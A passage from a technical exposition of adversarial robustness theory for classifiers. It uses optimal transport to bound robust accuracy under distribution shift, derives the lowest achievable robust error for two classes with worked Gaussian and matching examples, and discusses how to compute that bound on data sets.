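If accuracy falls at rate s, the best slack is √(cwd(D, S)/s), and the limit for D is 2·√(s·cwd(D, S)) below the accuracy on S at the same budget. In this example, the limit is 24.5 points below 75%. Because of the square root, the distance must fall to a quarter of its value to halve this loss, whereas the bound for average robustness shrinks in direct proportion to the distance.

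Markov's inequality can give a very loose bound because it uses only the mean distance. If every pair is exactly 0.05 apart and the slack δ is 0.05, no pair is more than δ apart, but Markov's inequality still allows a loss of 100 points. Computing Pr[d(x, z) > δ] directly from the plan is better, and finding the plan that minimizes this probability is better still. This minimization is another transport problem, with cost 1 for pairs more than δ apart and 0 for all others. *When Environments Shift* (2026) calls the minimum cost the Lévy–Prokhorov pseudo-metric. The best plan can change with δ, and it need not be the plan that gives W1.

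*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves that if this quantity is at most ρ, we can turn one distribution into the other by moving all of the mass by at most δ and then moving a share of at most ρ anywhere. In the bound above, the larger budget on S accounts for the first step, and the subtracted probability accounts for the second.

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels containing the right one with a chosen probability, has a similar guarantee. In *When Environments Shift*, the method accounts for long moves by raising the required probability by ρ and for short moves by widening its threshold. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also uses a larger budget. It bounds the loss on a shifted test distribution by a robust loss on the training sample at budget ε + σ, and the bound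 holds with probability approaching one as the sample grows.

### When every pair is close

If W∞(D|y, S|y) ≤ δ for every label y, some same-label plan puts every pair within δ, apart from pairs of total probability zero. Frank cites a proof that a plan attains the infimum in W∞, so this holds even when the distance is exactly δ. The subtracted probability then vanishes:

acc(h, D, ε) ≥ acc(h, S, ε + δ).

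The W∞ distance between D and S adds to the attack budget. If that distance is 0.1, robust accuracy on D at a budget of 0.5 is at least the robust accuracy on S at 0.6 and at most that on S at 0.4.

A single outlier can make this bound useless. Suppose we pair 10,000 real images with 10,000 synthetic ones of the same labels. In the best plan, 9,999 pairs are 0.05 apart, but the last real image is 20 away from every synthetic image with its label. W∞ is then at least 20, and the bound requires the classifier to withstand attacks of size 20.5 on the synthetic data. The mean distance rises only to 0.052, so the Markov bound loses 10.4 points with a slack of 0.5. Counting the distant pairs directly loses only 0.01 points, even with a slack of 0.05.

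Distributions with unbounded tails cause the same problem. If we stretch a normal distribution by 1%, the distance a point moves grows without limit as we get further from the mean, so W∞ is infinite. We therefore can't use the W∞ bound on the artificial data with which Sehwag and colleagues tested their theorem, because they changed the covariance of each class. For images, W∞ is finite because pixel values have a fixed range, but it can still be far larger than any budget of interest.

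### The attacker as a same-label transport plan

The W∞ distance also describes the attacker exactly. Moves that keep the label and cover at most ε are free, and all others have infinite cost, so the attacker can turn D into any distribution D′ that has the same label shares and satisfies W∞(D|y, D′|y) ≤ ε for every y. The robust error of h at ε is the largest ordinary error that h makes on any such D′:

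robust error of h at ε = max over D′ of Pr[ h(x′) ≠ y ], with (x′, y) drawn from D′.

As with average robustness, changing a label must have infinite cost. Otherwise the attacker could relabel a correctly classified cat as a dog, and the classifier would be counted as wrong on an unchanged picture.

To prove the formula, we first show that the error on any allowed D′ is at most the robust error. The plan pairs each attacked input x′ with an original x at most ε away, so h can err at x′ only if there is an error within ε of x. We then show that some allowed D′ attains the robust error. Moving each vulnerable input to an error within ε and leaving the other inputs in place gives such a D′.

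This last step needs a measurable rule that picks one error for each vulnerable input, since otherwise the attacked inputs may not have a well-defined distribution. Pydi and Jog prove that such a rule exists when the inputs form a complete separable metric space and the region where h errs on each label is a Borel set. The set of vulnerable inputs may not be Borel, but it is a continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends uniquely to such sets. Under these conditions, an attacker who sends each input to a single point does as well as one who splits an input's mass or chooses its destination at random.

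In Euclidean space, if the class-conditional distributions have densities, the error regions need only be Lebesgue measurable. Counting inputs that have an error within ε then gives the same result as counting inputs whose distance to the errors, r_y(x), is at most ε. The two counts differ only on inputs where r_y(x) equals ε but no error lies at exactly that distance, and Pydi and Jog show that the set of such inputs has zero volume.

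They extend the formula to other losses. Peyré proves for finite data sets that the worst average loss equals the average of each input's worst loss. This equality also holds for any distribution and every non-negative Borel measurable loss. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, as every continuous loss is, some deterministic attack attains the worst average. Frank uses the same W∞ balls in minimax arguments about the losses that training minimizes in place of the error rate.

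The budgets add for whole distributions because W∞ obeys the triangle inequality. If D|y is within δ of S|y in W∞, then any distribution the attacker can make from D|y with budget ε is within ε + δ of S|y, so an attacker with budget ε + δ could make it from S|y.

### Replacing the budget with a penalty

Some training methods let the attacker move an input any distance but charge for the move. With a price λ on squared distance, the attacker maximizes

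E[ ℓ(x′, y) − λ·d(x, x′)² ],

where ℓ(x′, y) is the classifier's loss at the attacked input. The attacker can still treat each input separately, as with a hard budget. Under a limit on the mean distance, by contrast, moving one input further leaves less distance for the others.

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, moving a correctly classified input a distance r to reach an error increases the attacker's score only when λr² is less than 1. With λ = 4, the attacker moves the inputs less than 0.5 from an error, which are essentially the inputs that a hard budget of 0.5 exposes. But an input at distance 0.25 from an error adds 1 to the count under the hard budget and only 1 − 4·0.0625 = 0.75 under the penalty. The penalized score is therefore not the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, so we cannot compare it directly with a published robust error.

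Training usually uses cross-entropy instead, which keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label. How far an input moves then depends on both λ and the classifier. Bai and colleagues note that a given λ may be optimal for some limit on the transport distance, but it is not guaranteed to be close to optimal for the desired limit.

A large enough penalty on moving the input makes the attacker's problem easy, because it outweighs the curvature of the loss and leaves a single local maximum. But Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that such a large penalty keeps attacked inputs so close to the originals that training offers little protection. With a smaller penalty, there can be many local maxima, and gradient ascent from the original input may stop at a poor one.

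### Attacks that waste distance

Transport theory gives a partial test of whether an attack is optimal. If swapping the destinations of two attacked inputs from the same class would reduce the total squared distance, the attack is not optimal, because the swap lowers the penalty while keeping the same attacked points and so the same losses. The same argument applies to rearrangements of any number of inputs. A map is cyclically monotone if no such rearrangement reduces the total squared distance, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that every attack that is optimal for their penalized objective has this property.

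Attacks that climb the gradient separately from each input often produce maps that are not cyclically monotone. On a line, the map is always cyclically monotone if the steps are small enough, because two paths cannot cross. In the plane, swapping two inputs' destinations can reduce the total squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with λ = 3 and a loss with two peaks, in which (−1, 1) moves to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) moves to (−3.96, −2.00). The total squared distance is 36.6, and swapping the destinations would reduce it to 28.0.

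The Monge gap is the average excess in squared distance, here about 4.3 per input. An attack falls short of the optimum by at least λ times this gap, or about 13 in the example. An attack with a gap of zero is not necessarily optimal, since leaving every input unchanged has a gap of zero but is usually a poor attack.

The paper proposes two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient steps with reassignment, in which each input takes the attacked point in the current batch that gives it the highest loss after the penalty. The second trains a neural network to represent a convex function and uses that function's gradient as the attack, which makes the map cyclically monotone by construction.

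For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They then trained it for another 50 epochs against each kind of attack, with λ = 30 for the penalized attacks. They tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, at a hard Euclidean budget of 0.5.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Monge gap |
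|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12% | 0.20% | – |
| Hard budget of 0.5 | 90.05% | 50.26% | 0.0008 |
| Penalty, separate gradient ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 0.0008 |
| Penalty, unconstrained neural network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 0.0033 |
| Penalty, multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 0.0005 |
| Penalty, gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 |

Among the networks trained against attacks, those trained with the two new methods are the most accurate both with and without an attack, though training with the convex network took about six times as long as training with a hard budget. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from saving distance. Multiplying the gap for separate gradient ascent by λ gives a lower bound of only about 0.024 on the shortfall in cross-entropy. Multi-start ascent also took 30 gradient steps instead of 20 and used different step sizes. In a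 regression experiment with one-dimensional data, multi-start ascent still did better even though ordinary ascent is already cyclically monotone there, so reassignment also helps by giving each input more starting points.

Labels complicate the explanation further. The theory treats an input and its label as a single vector, but the image experiments move the pixels and keep the labels fixed, so the swapping argument works only within a class. Suppose a classifier labels points below 0.5 "cat" and all others "dog", and the attacker moves a cat from 0.4 to 0.51 and a dog from 0.6 to 0.49. Swapping the destinations would shorten both moves, but it would also undo both errors. An optimal attack on labelled data can therefore have a positive Monge gap if we compute the gap from the inputs alone.

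Multi-start ascent can handle this case if it scores the candidate points for each input using that input's label, and the resulting map is then cyclically monotone within each class. The convex network is more restrictive because its map appears to receive the pixels without the label. In the published parameter counts, each extra unit of rank in its quadratic term adds 3,072 parameters, exactly the number of pixel values in an image. On a line, a single map of this kind must keep points in order, so it cannot make both moves in the cat and dog example. It therefore represents a weaker attacker than one who knows the labels, even though training against it gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

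## Finding the lowest robust error any classifier can reach on two classes

The bounds so far compare one classifier's robustness on two data distributions. To find the best robustness any classifier could reach on a single distribution, we need to compare inputs from different classes. Under attack, a classifier gets at least one input of each indistinguishable pair wrong, and we can add up these errors as long as no input belongs to two pairs. A transport plan avoids counting any mass twice, because it never uses more mass at a point than the class has there.

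Suppose cats and dogs are equally common. A between-class plan pairs inputs x from D|cat with inputs x′ from D|dog. A pair costs 0 if some point lies within ε of both inputs, and 1 otherwise. Let C be the lowest cost of any plan, which is the smallest share of pairs that a plan must leave distinguishable. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

optimal robust error = (1 − C)/2.

If C is 1, some classifier makes no errors under attack, and if C is 0, no classifier beats random guessing. When ε is 0, C is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the lowest possible ordinary error.

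For example, let ε be 0.5, with cats at 1, 6.5 and 9 on a line and dogs at 0, 2 and 6. Inputs are indistinguishable if they are at most 1 apart. The cat at 1 is indistinguishable from the dogs at 0 and 2, but it can be paired with only one of them. The best plan pairs the cat at 1 with the dog at 0, the cat at 6.5 with the dog at 6, and the cat at 9 with the dog at 2. Only the last of these three pairs is distinguishable, so the optimal robust error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, or two of the six inputs.

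### Every plan gives a lower limit on error

For any classifier h and any between-class plan, the attacker can make h err on either the cat or the dog in each indistinguishable pair. The shares of cats and dogs that h gets wrong under attack therefore add up to at least 1 minus the plan's cost. If the classes are equally common, that sum is twice the robust error, so the robust error is at least (1 − cost)/2. The lowest-cost plan gives the highest lower bound, (1 − C)/2.

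The plan also defines an attack that moves both members of each indistinguishable pair to a common point and leaves all other inputs in place. The distributions of attacked cats and attacked dogs then share at least 1 − C of their mass, so the total variation distance between them is at most C.

Bhagoji and colleagues also go in the other direction, from attacks to plans. Given any attack on the cats and any attack on the dogs, they compose three plans. The first takes the cats to the attacked cats, the second takes the attacked cats to the attacked dogs while leaving as much mass as possible in place, and the third takes the attacked dogs back to the original dogs. Mass that stays in place in the second plan links a cat and a dog through a point that the attacker can reach from both, so it costs nothing. The composed plan therefore costs at most the total variation distance between the attacked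 classes. Together, the two directions show that C is the smallest total variation distance to which any attack can bring the two classes.

This attack works against every classifier, so the attacker can choose it without knowing the classifier. Pydi and Jog model this as a game and prove that neither player gains by moving second. In Euclidean space, both players have an optimal strategy.

However, an attacker who moves first may have to split the mass at a point, which is never necessary against a known classifier. In an example from Dohmatob (2020), *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, ε = 1, a third of the cats are at each of −2, 0 and 2, and half of the dogs are at each of −2 and 2. If half of the cats at 0 move left and half move right, the attacker can make the classes identical, and the optimal robust error is 1/2. If all the mass at each point must move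 together, the attacked mass at any location is a multiple of 1/3 for cats and of 1/2 for dogs. The total variation distance is then at least 1/6, and a classifier designed for that attack can reduce its error to 5/12. Dohmatob proves that splitting is unnecessary when both classes have densities.

### Dual functions give a classifier that reaches the limit

We still need a classifier whose robust error is only (1 − C)/2. We can find one through Kantorovich duality, using the functions f for cats and g for dogs.

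Every classifier h defines two such functions. Let g(x′) be 1 if h labels every point within ε of x′ "dog", and 0 otherwise. Let f(x) be 0 if h labels every point within ε of x "cat", and 1 otherwise. The difference g(x′) − f(x) is 1 only when h withstands attacks on both inputs, which is possible only if the pair is distinguishable. The difference therefore never exceeds the cost of the pair, so f and g satisfy the dual constraint. The dual value E[g(x′)] − E[f(x)] is h's robust accuracy on dogs minus its robust error on cats, which equals 1 minus twice its overall robust error.

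To go from dual functions to a classifier, Bhagoji and colleagues follow chains of inputs through an optimal plan. The method is easiest to see with n cats and n dogs of equal weight and a one-to-one plan:

1. Mark every dog that the plan leaves in a distinguishable pair.
2. Mark every cat that is indistinguishable from a marked dog.
3. Mark the dogs that the plan pairs with marked cats, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

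No marked cat can be in a distinguishable pair. If one were, we could pair each dog in the chain that led to it with the next cat in the chain. This would leave fewer distinguishable pairs, which is impossible because the plan was already optimal. So the partner of each marked cat is a marked dog, and the only other marked dogs are the nC from step 1.

We can now define a classifier that labels a point "dog" if the attacker can reach it from a marked dog, and "cat" otherwise. It withstands attacks on every marked dog. It also withstands attacks on every unmarked cat, because the attacker cannot move an unmarked cat to a point reachable from a marked dog. Together these make up at least n + nC of the 2n inputs, so the robust error is at most (1 − C)/2. The marks also give optimal dual functions, with g equal to 1 on marked dogs and f equal to 1 on marked cats.

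In the example with six animals, we first mark the dog at 2, then the cat at 1, then the dog at 0. The classifier outputs "dog" on the intervals from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. Under attack, it misclassifies only the cat at 1 and the dog at 6.

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, for finite data, the theorem is essentially the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem about graphs. The largest number of indistinguishable pairs with no input in common equals the smallest number of inputs needed to include at least one from every indistinguishable pair. The general theorem covers distributions on complete separable metric spaces. A reviewer of their submitted draft noticed that one condition restricted the theorem to discrete data, though the lower limit on error did not depend on that condition. The published proof avoids it.

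Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof, which starts from Strassen's theorem. This is the form that duality takes for costs of 0 and 1:

C = sup over closed sets A of { Pr[a dog lies in A] − Pr[a cat lies within 2ε of A] }.

Any set A defines a classifier that labels every point within ε of A "dog" and every other point "cat". This classifier withstands attacks on all the dogs in A. A cat is vulnerable only if it lies within ε of the "dog" region, which by the triangle inequality puts it within 2ε of A. So if the fraction of dogs in A minus the fraction of cats within 2ε of A is close to C, the classifier's robust error is close to (1 − C)/2. The proof also shows that very irregular regions give no advantage, because closed regions come just as close to the optimum.

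If we consider only some classifiers, such as neural networks of a fixed size, (1 − C)/2 is still a lower bound on their robust error, but perhaps none of them reaches it.

### Unequal class shares

When one class is more common than the other, we use a partial plan, which pairs some of the cats' mass with an equal amount of the dogs' mass and leaves the rest unpaired. The optimal robust error is the largest mass that a partial plan can put into indistinguishable pairs, counting each pair's mass once. When the classes are equally common, each has mass 1/2 and the optimal robust error is (1 − C)/2.

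The proof hardly changes. Each unit of paired mass forces one unit of error, and the marking procedure now starts from the unpaired dogs.

Suppose 30% of inputs are dogs at 1, 20% are cats at 0, and 50% are cats at 10, with ε = 1. Only the dogs and the cats at 0 form indistinguishable pairs. The number of cats at 0 limits the paired mass to 20%, which is the optimal robust error. A classifier reaches this error by labeling everything from 0 to 2 "dog", which misclassifies the cats at 0. If there were more cats at 0 than dogs at 1, labeling everything "cat" and misclassifying the dogs would give a lower error.

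In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog write this result as a formula. Let C′ be the lowest cost of pairing the whole rarer class with some part of the commoner one. Then

optimal robust error = (share of the rarer class) · (1 − C′).

In the example, C′ is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.3 · 2/3, which is again 20%. The lowest robust error never exceeds the rarer class's share, because a classifier can always give every input the more common label.

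Kim and Kwon show that partial transport also describes an attacker who is penalized for each move instead of having a fixed budget. They prove that the optimal soft classifier against this attacker is unique, except where its value has no effect. The proof requires that the cost function is strictly convex and meets some growth conditions, that the classes have densities with connected supports, and that the best partial plan leaves some mass unpaired.

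### Midpoints and the triangle inequality

In practice, people treat two inputs as indistinguishable if they are at most 2ε apart. The triangle inequality justifies one direction of this test, that indistinguishable inputs are at most 2ε apart. If a point z lies within ε of both x and x′, then d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ 2ε.

The converse requires a point within ε of both inputs. In a space with midpoints, any two points have a third halfway between them, so inputs at most 2ε apart always have such a point. Every normed vector space has midpoints. Without midpoints, the converse can fail. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0 and 2, all cats are at 0, all dogs are at 2, and ε is 1. The inputs are exactly 2ε apart, so the distance test gives C = 0 and an error of 1/2. But the attacker can't move either input, so a classifier can get everything right. Pydi and Jog mention another space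 without midpoints, where any two different points are 1 apart.

Stored images have the same problem, because their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 2.5 levels, the values 0 and 5 pass the distance test, but the attacker can bring them no closer than 2 and 3. If the limit is a whole number of levels, the test is exact, because whenever two values pass, some whole number is within the limit of both.

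Without midpoints, the distance test may count too many pairs as indistinguishable, so (1 − C)/2 may be higher than the true optimum. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this by defining the cost by whether the sets of points the attacker can reach from the two inputs overlap, which is correct in every space. Their version also covers attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing a few pixels. Dohmatob's general bound also avoids the problem, by pairing only inputs at most ε apart. These are always indistinguishable, because the attacker can move one input onto the other, but in a space with midpoints the bound misses all the indistinguishable pairs between ε and 2ε apart.

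Like the cutoff cost for robust accuracy at a fixed budget, this cost of 0 or 1 violates the triangle inequality. So does C, as Pydi and Jog show with three distributions that put all their mass at 0, 2ε and 4ε respectively. Only the distributions at 0 and 4ε are distinguishable. So even if no classifier can tell cats from foxes or foxes from dogs under attack, one may still be able to tell cats from dogs.

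If we let the budget grow along the chain, a weaker inequality holds. Write C_ε(P, R) for the lowest cost at budget ε. In a space with midpoints,

C_(ε+δ)(P, R) ≤ C_ε(P, Q) + C_δ(Q, R).

This holds because if x and z are more than 2(ε + δ) apart, then any y is more than 2ε from x or more than 2δ from z. Gluing the two optimal plans gives the inequality for whole distributions.

The sharp cutoff at 2ε also means that a tiny change in the data can have a large effect on the optimal robust error. If all cats are at 0 and all dogs are at exactly 2ε, this error is 1/2, but it drops to 0 if the dogs are any further away.

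### Bounds from the geometry of the classes

Finding C exactly requires the best plan for this particular cost. Pydi and Jog and Dohmatob also derive bounds from simpler properties of the two classes, such as the Wasserstein distances between them. W_p is the p-th root of the smallest mean p-th power of distance over all plans. Applying Markov's inequality to the best plan for W_p gives C ≤ (W_p/2ε)^p, and therefore

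optimal robust error ≥ ½·(1 − (W_p/2ε)^p).

This bound can be far below the optimum. Suppose all dogs are at 0 and the cats are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The only transport plan gives W1 = 0.5. At ε = 0.4, all cats up to 0.8 are indistinguishable from dogs, so the optimal robust error is 40%. The bound gives about 19% with p = 1 and less than 26% with any other p. By contrast, W∞ gives an exact condition for classes with bounded support. Pydi and Jog prove that no classifier beats guessing (C = 0) if and only if W∞ ≤ 2ε.

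Dohmatob's bounds use the distance of each class from a central point. Suppose a cat lies further than t from the cats' centre with probability at most a(t), and the same holds for dogs. Let s be the distance between the two centres. By the triangle inequality, a cat and a dog can be more than 2ε apart only if at least one of them is more than ε − s/2 from its own centre. This has probability at most 2·a(ε − s/2), so for every ε ≥ s/2,

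optimal robust error ≥ ½ − a(ε − s/2).

Dohmatob writes the bound for pairs at most ε apart, and the version here uses 2ε, which is correct in a space with midpoints.

The bound can be loose. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions (the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image), and an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε, a(t) can be 2·3072·exp(−t²/2). The bound then reaches 49% when ε exceeds half the distance between the centres by about 5.2. The true optimum is already 50% when ε equals half that distance, because the attacker can then shift the two classes onto each other. The bound is weaker because its proof works for every transport plan, including one that pairs cats and dogs at random. It is useful when we know little about the classes except how quickly their tails fall off.

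### Two normal distributions

For normal distributions with the same covariance, the optimum has an exact formula. Let the cats have mean μ and the dogs mean −μ, with equal shares and identity covariance. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

optimal robust error = Q(α), where α = min { ‖μ − z‖₂ : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The norm ‖z‖ measures the size of the attacker's perturbation, while the Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂ comes from the shape of the data. So α is the Euclidean distance from μ to the set of perturbations the attacker can make.

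We only need one transport plan and one classifier that give the same error, which avoids an infeasible search over all plans or all classifiers. In the plan that Bhagoji and colleagues call "translate and pair", the attacker shifts every cat by −z and every dog by +z, then pairs the mass of the two shifted distributions wherever they overlap. The shifted means are μ − z and −(μ − z), and the total variation distance between the shifted classes is 1 − 2Q(‖μ − z‖₂). No classifier can therefore have robust error below Q(‖μ − z‖₂). The allowed z closest to μ gives the largest lower bound, Q(α).

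The classifier uses the same z. It sets w = μ − z and labels x "cat" when wᵀx is positive. An attacker can lower wᵀx for a cat by at most wᵀz, the largest value of wᵀv over allowed moves v, because z is the allowed move closest to μ. Under the strongest attack, wᵀx for cats therefore has mean wᵀμ − wᵀz = ‖w‖₂² and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The classifier errs on cats with probability Q(‖w‖₂) = Q(α), and by symmetry it errs on dogs with the same probability. If α is 0, guessing is optimal.

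The plan shows that no classifier can have a robust error below Q(α), and the linear classifier achieves Q(α). Neither proof requires comparing the plan or the classifier with alternatives. Pydi and Jog use the same method for normal, uniform and triangular distributions on a line, and remark that it is easy to guess the classifier's region but hard to find a matching plan.

If the attacker's budget limits Euclidean distance, the best move is parallel to μ, and α = ‖μ‖₂ − ε. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1, the lowest possible error is Q(2) ≈ 2.3% without an attack and Q(1) ≈ 15.9% with one. The same linear classifier is optimal in both cases, so robustness does not reduce accuracy on unperturbed data.

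This changes if the attacker can alter each feature by up to ε, as with the ℓ∞ distance. The best attack then reduces every component of μ by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than that. With μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, the attack reduces μ to (1.5, 0), so the second feature no longer helps separate the classes. The optimal robust classifier ignores that feature and has a robust error of Q(1.5), about 6.7%. The classifier that is optimal without an attack uses both features. Its ordinary error is 2.0%, compared with 2.3% for the robust classifier, but its robust error is 7.3%.

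The difference grows when there are many weak features. Suppose one component of μ is 2, a hundred others are 0.3, and ε is 0.3.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all features by their means | 0.016% | 17.3% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The first row has the lowest possible ordinary error, and the second has the lowest possible robust error. Together, the weak features are very informative without an attack, but an attacker can erase all of them. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data. If the features are uncorrelated but have different standard deviations σ_j, Dohmatob's calculation gives α² as the sum of (|μ_j| − ε)²/σ_j² over the features with |μ_j| > ε.

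The optimal attack on these distributions adds one fixed vector to every cat image and the opposite vector to every dog image. Dohmatob connects such attacks with universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that each make a network misclassify many images.

With unequal class shares, the optimal boundary depends on the budget even for a Euclidean attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the rule for cats with share p and ε < ‖μ‖₂, which is to label x "cat" when that thesis's formula gives

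(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)·μᵀx > ½·ln((1 − p)/p).

Suppose ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and 20% of inputs are cats. Measured along μ, the best boundary is at 0.35 without an attack and at 0.69 when ε = 1, so it moves towards the rarer class. At ε = 1, this boundary gives a robust error of 11.2%, compared with 12.3% for the original one. Once ε reaches 2, the best classifier labels everything "dog".

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that when the budget ε is small, the boundary of an optimal robust classifier stays close to that of the ordinary optimal classifier within any bounded region. The distance between them shrinks with ε at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The result requires that the ordinary boundary be sufficiently regular and that the class densities not be nearly equal over a wide area around it.

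### Bounds that start from ordinary error

Other limits on robustness come from concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the mass lies close to any set that has a non-negligible share of it. If a classifier's errors form such a set, most inputs are close to an error.

For a class with a normal distribution and identity covariance, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier errs on a share Q(t) of the class, then at least Q(t − ε) of the class lies within Euclidean distance ε of an error. An ordinary error of 1% corresponds to t ≈ 2.33, so at ε = 3 the robust error on that class is at least 75%. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input is about 55 from the class mean, so a move of 3 is small by comparison.

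These concentration bounds give no useful limit when the classifier makes no errors without an attack. The transport bound can still be positive in that case, because it depends only on the positions of the two classes. If all cats are at 0 and all dogs are at 1, a classifier can have no ordinary errors, yet the optimal robust error is 50% at ε = 0.5. Bhagoji and colleagues stress this advantage because the classes in their image experiments are separable without an attack. They add that the transport bound applies at every budget, while concentration bounds become useful only above some threshold.

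The transport bound can be close to zero even for data on which an actual classifier is very fragile. Suppose the two normal distributions have means at distance 10 from the origin in opposite directions. At ε = 3, the transport bound gives an optimal robust error of Q(7), about one in a trillion. But by the concentration bound, a classifier that errs on 1% of each class without an attack has a robust error of at least 75%.

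## Computing the two-class bound on a data set

For a finite data set with two classes, we can compute the optimal robust error exactly by matching points of one class with points of the other. Bhagoji and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Choose the norm that measures perturbations and the attack budget ε.
2. Compute the distance from every point of one class to every point of the other.
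3. Mark each pair at most 2ε apart. In a space with midpoints, these are exactly the indistinguishable pairs.
4. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest set of marked pairs with no point in common.
5. Divide the number of matched pairs by the total number of points.

With n points in each class and M matched pairs, the best transport plan leaves a fraction C = 1 − M/n of the pairs distinguishable. Step 5 therefore gives M/(2n), which equals the theorem's (1 − C)/2.

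### Six points on a line

Suppose class A has points at 0, 1 and 5, class B has points at 0.8, 1.6 and 9, and ε = 0.5. We mark in bold the pairs that are at most 1 apart.

| | B at 0.8 | B at 1.6 | B at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | **0.8** | 1.6 | 9 |
| A at 1 | **0.2** | **0.6** | 8 |
| A at 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4 |

We can match 0 with 0.8 and 1 with 1.6. We cannot match a third pair because neither 5 nor 9 is in a marked pair. Every classifier therefore misclassifies at least two of the six points under attack, so its robust error is at least 1/3.

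To show that two losses are enough, we use a vertex cover, a set of points that includes at least one point from every marked pair. The points 1 and 0.8 form one. Let a classifier ignore them and give every input the label of the nearest remaining point. Remaining points of different classes are more than 2ε apart. If the attacker moves one of them by at most ε, it stays within ε of its original position and, by the triangle inequality, more than ε from every remaining point of the other class, so the classifier labels it correctly.

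No vertex cover can be smaller than a matching, because the cover must include a different point from each matched pair. Finding a cover and a matching of the same size therefore proves that both are optimal. With two classes, the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The smallest cover need not be unique. Here we could also give up 0 and 1, or 0.8 and 1.6, so the data determine how many points a classifier must give up but not which ones.

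The same distances can be used for every budget ε. The optimal robust error in this example is 0 for ε below 0.1, 1/6 from 0.1, 1/3 from 0.4, and 1/2 from 2 upwards.

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) defend against adversarial examples by deleting a smallest vertex cover from the training data, then training a nearest-neighbour classifier or decision trees on the rest. On nine data sets, this increased the average perturbation needed to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives conditions under which classifiers trained this way approach the optimal robust classifier as the data set grows.

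### Classes of different sizes

If the classes have different sizes and every point counts equally, step 5 still gives the exact answer. If each class should instead count for half of the error whatever its size, points in the smaller class weigh more, and a one-to-one matching is no longer enough. For this case, Dohmatob gives a linear program that can split a point's weight among several partners.

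The same paper also offers a shortcut, which computes C as the average of the two classes' unmatched shares, but this can give the wrong value when the class sizes differ. Suppose class A has one point at 0 and class B has points at 0 and 10, with a small budget. The unmatched shares are 0 and 1/2, so the shortcut gives C = 1/4 and a robust error of 3/8. But a classifier that labels 0 "A" and 10 "B" errs only on the B point at 0, which has weight 1/4. Its robust error is 1/4, so 3/8 is not a valid lower bound. The linear program gives the correct value of 1/4.

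### Time and memory

With 2,000 points per class, the 4 million distances take up 32 megabytes at 8 bytes each. With 100,000 points per class, they take up 80 gigabytes. We can save memory by computing the distances in blocks and storing only the marked pairs, which are usually few when ε is small. The computing time still grows with the product of the class sizes and the number of pixels.

To find the matching, Bhagoji and colleagues pass the full table of costs to SciPy's assignment solver, whose worst-case running time grows with the cube of the class size. Yang and colleagues instead suggest the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which takes time proportional to m√n for m marked pairs and n points in total. For 5,000 points per class and 10,000 marked pairs, m√n is a million, while the cube of the class size is 125 billion. The advantage shrinks as ε grows and more pairs come within range.

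Matching the closest pairs first can miss the maximum matching that the bound requires. In the six-point example, the closest pair is 1 and 0.8, and once we match them, no other marked pair is available. Graph theorists call this matching maximal because we cannot add a pair to it, but it is not maximum because another matching has more pairs. Matching algorithms avoid the problem by revising earlier choices, here by separating 1 and 0.8, then matching 0 with 0.8 and 1 with 1.6.

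A maximal matching is still useful when the data set is too large for an exact answer. Any matching gives a valid lower bound on robust error, and the points of a maximal matching form a vertex cover, since otherwise we could add another pair. The single pair 1 and 0.8 therefore puts the optimal robust error between 1/6 and 1/3. For problems with many classes, *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) also takes shortcuts that can only lower the computed value, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

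### Duplicates and wrong labels

If the same image appears in both classes, the two copies are at distance 0, so they form a marked pair at every budget. Such duplicates are rare in common image data sets. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four images with conflicting labels among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, three among 20,000 from CIFAR-100, and none in CIFAR-10.

Changing one point's label changes the size of the maximum matching by at most one, so four wrong labels among 40,000 points can shift the bound by at most 0.01 percentage points. The smallest distance between the classes is much more sensitive, because a single duplicate with conflicting labels reduces it to zero. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports one such duplicate and one very noisy image in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Removing three of its 73,257 training images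 left the classes clearly separated.

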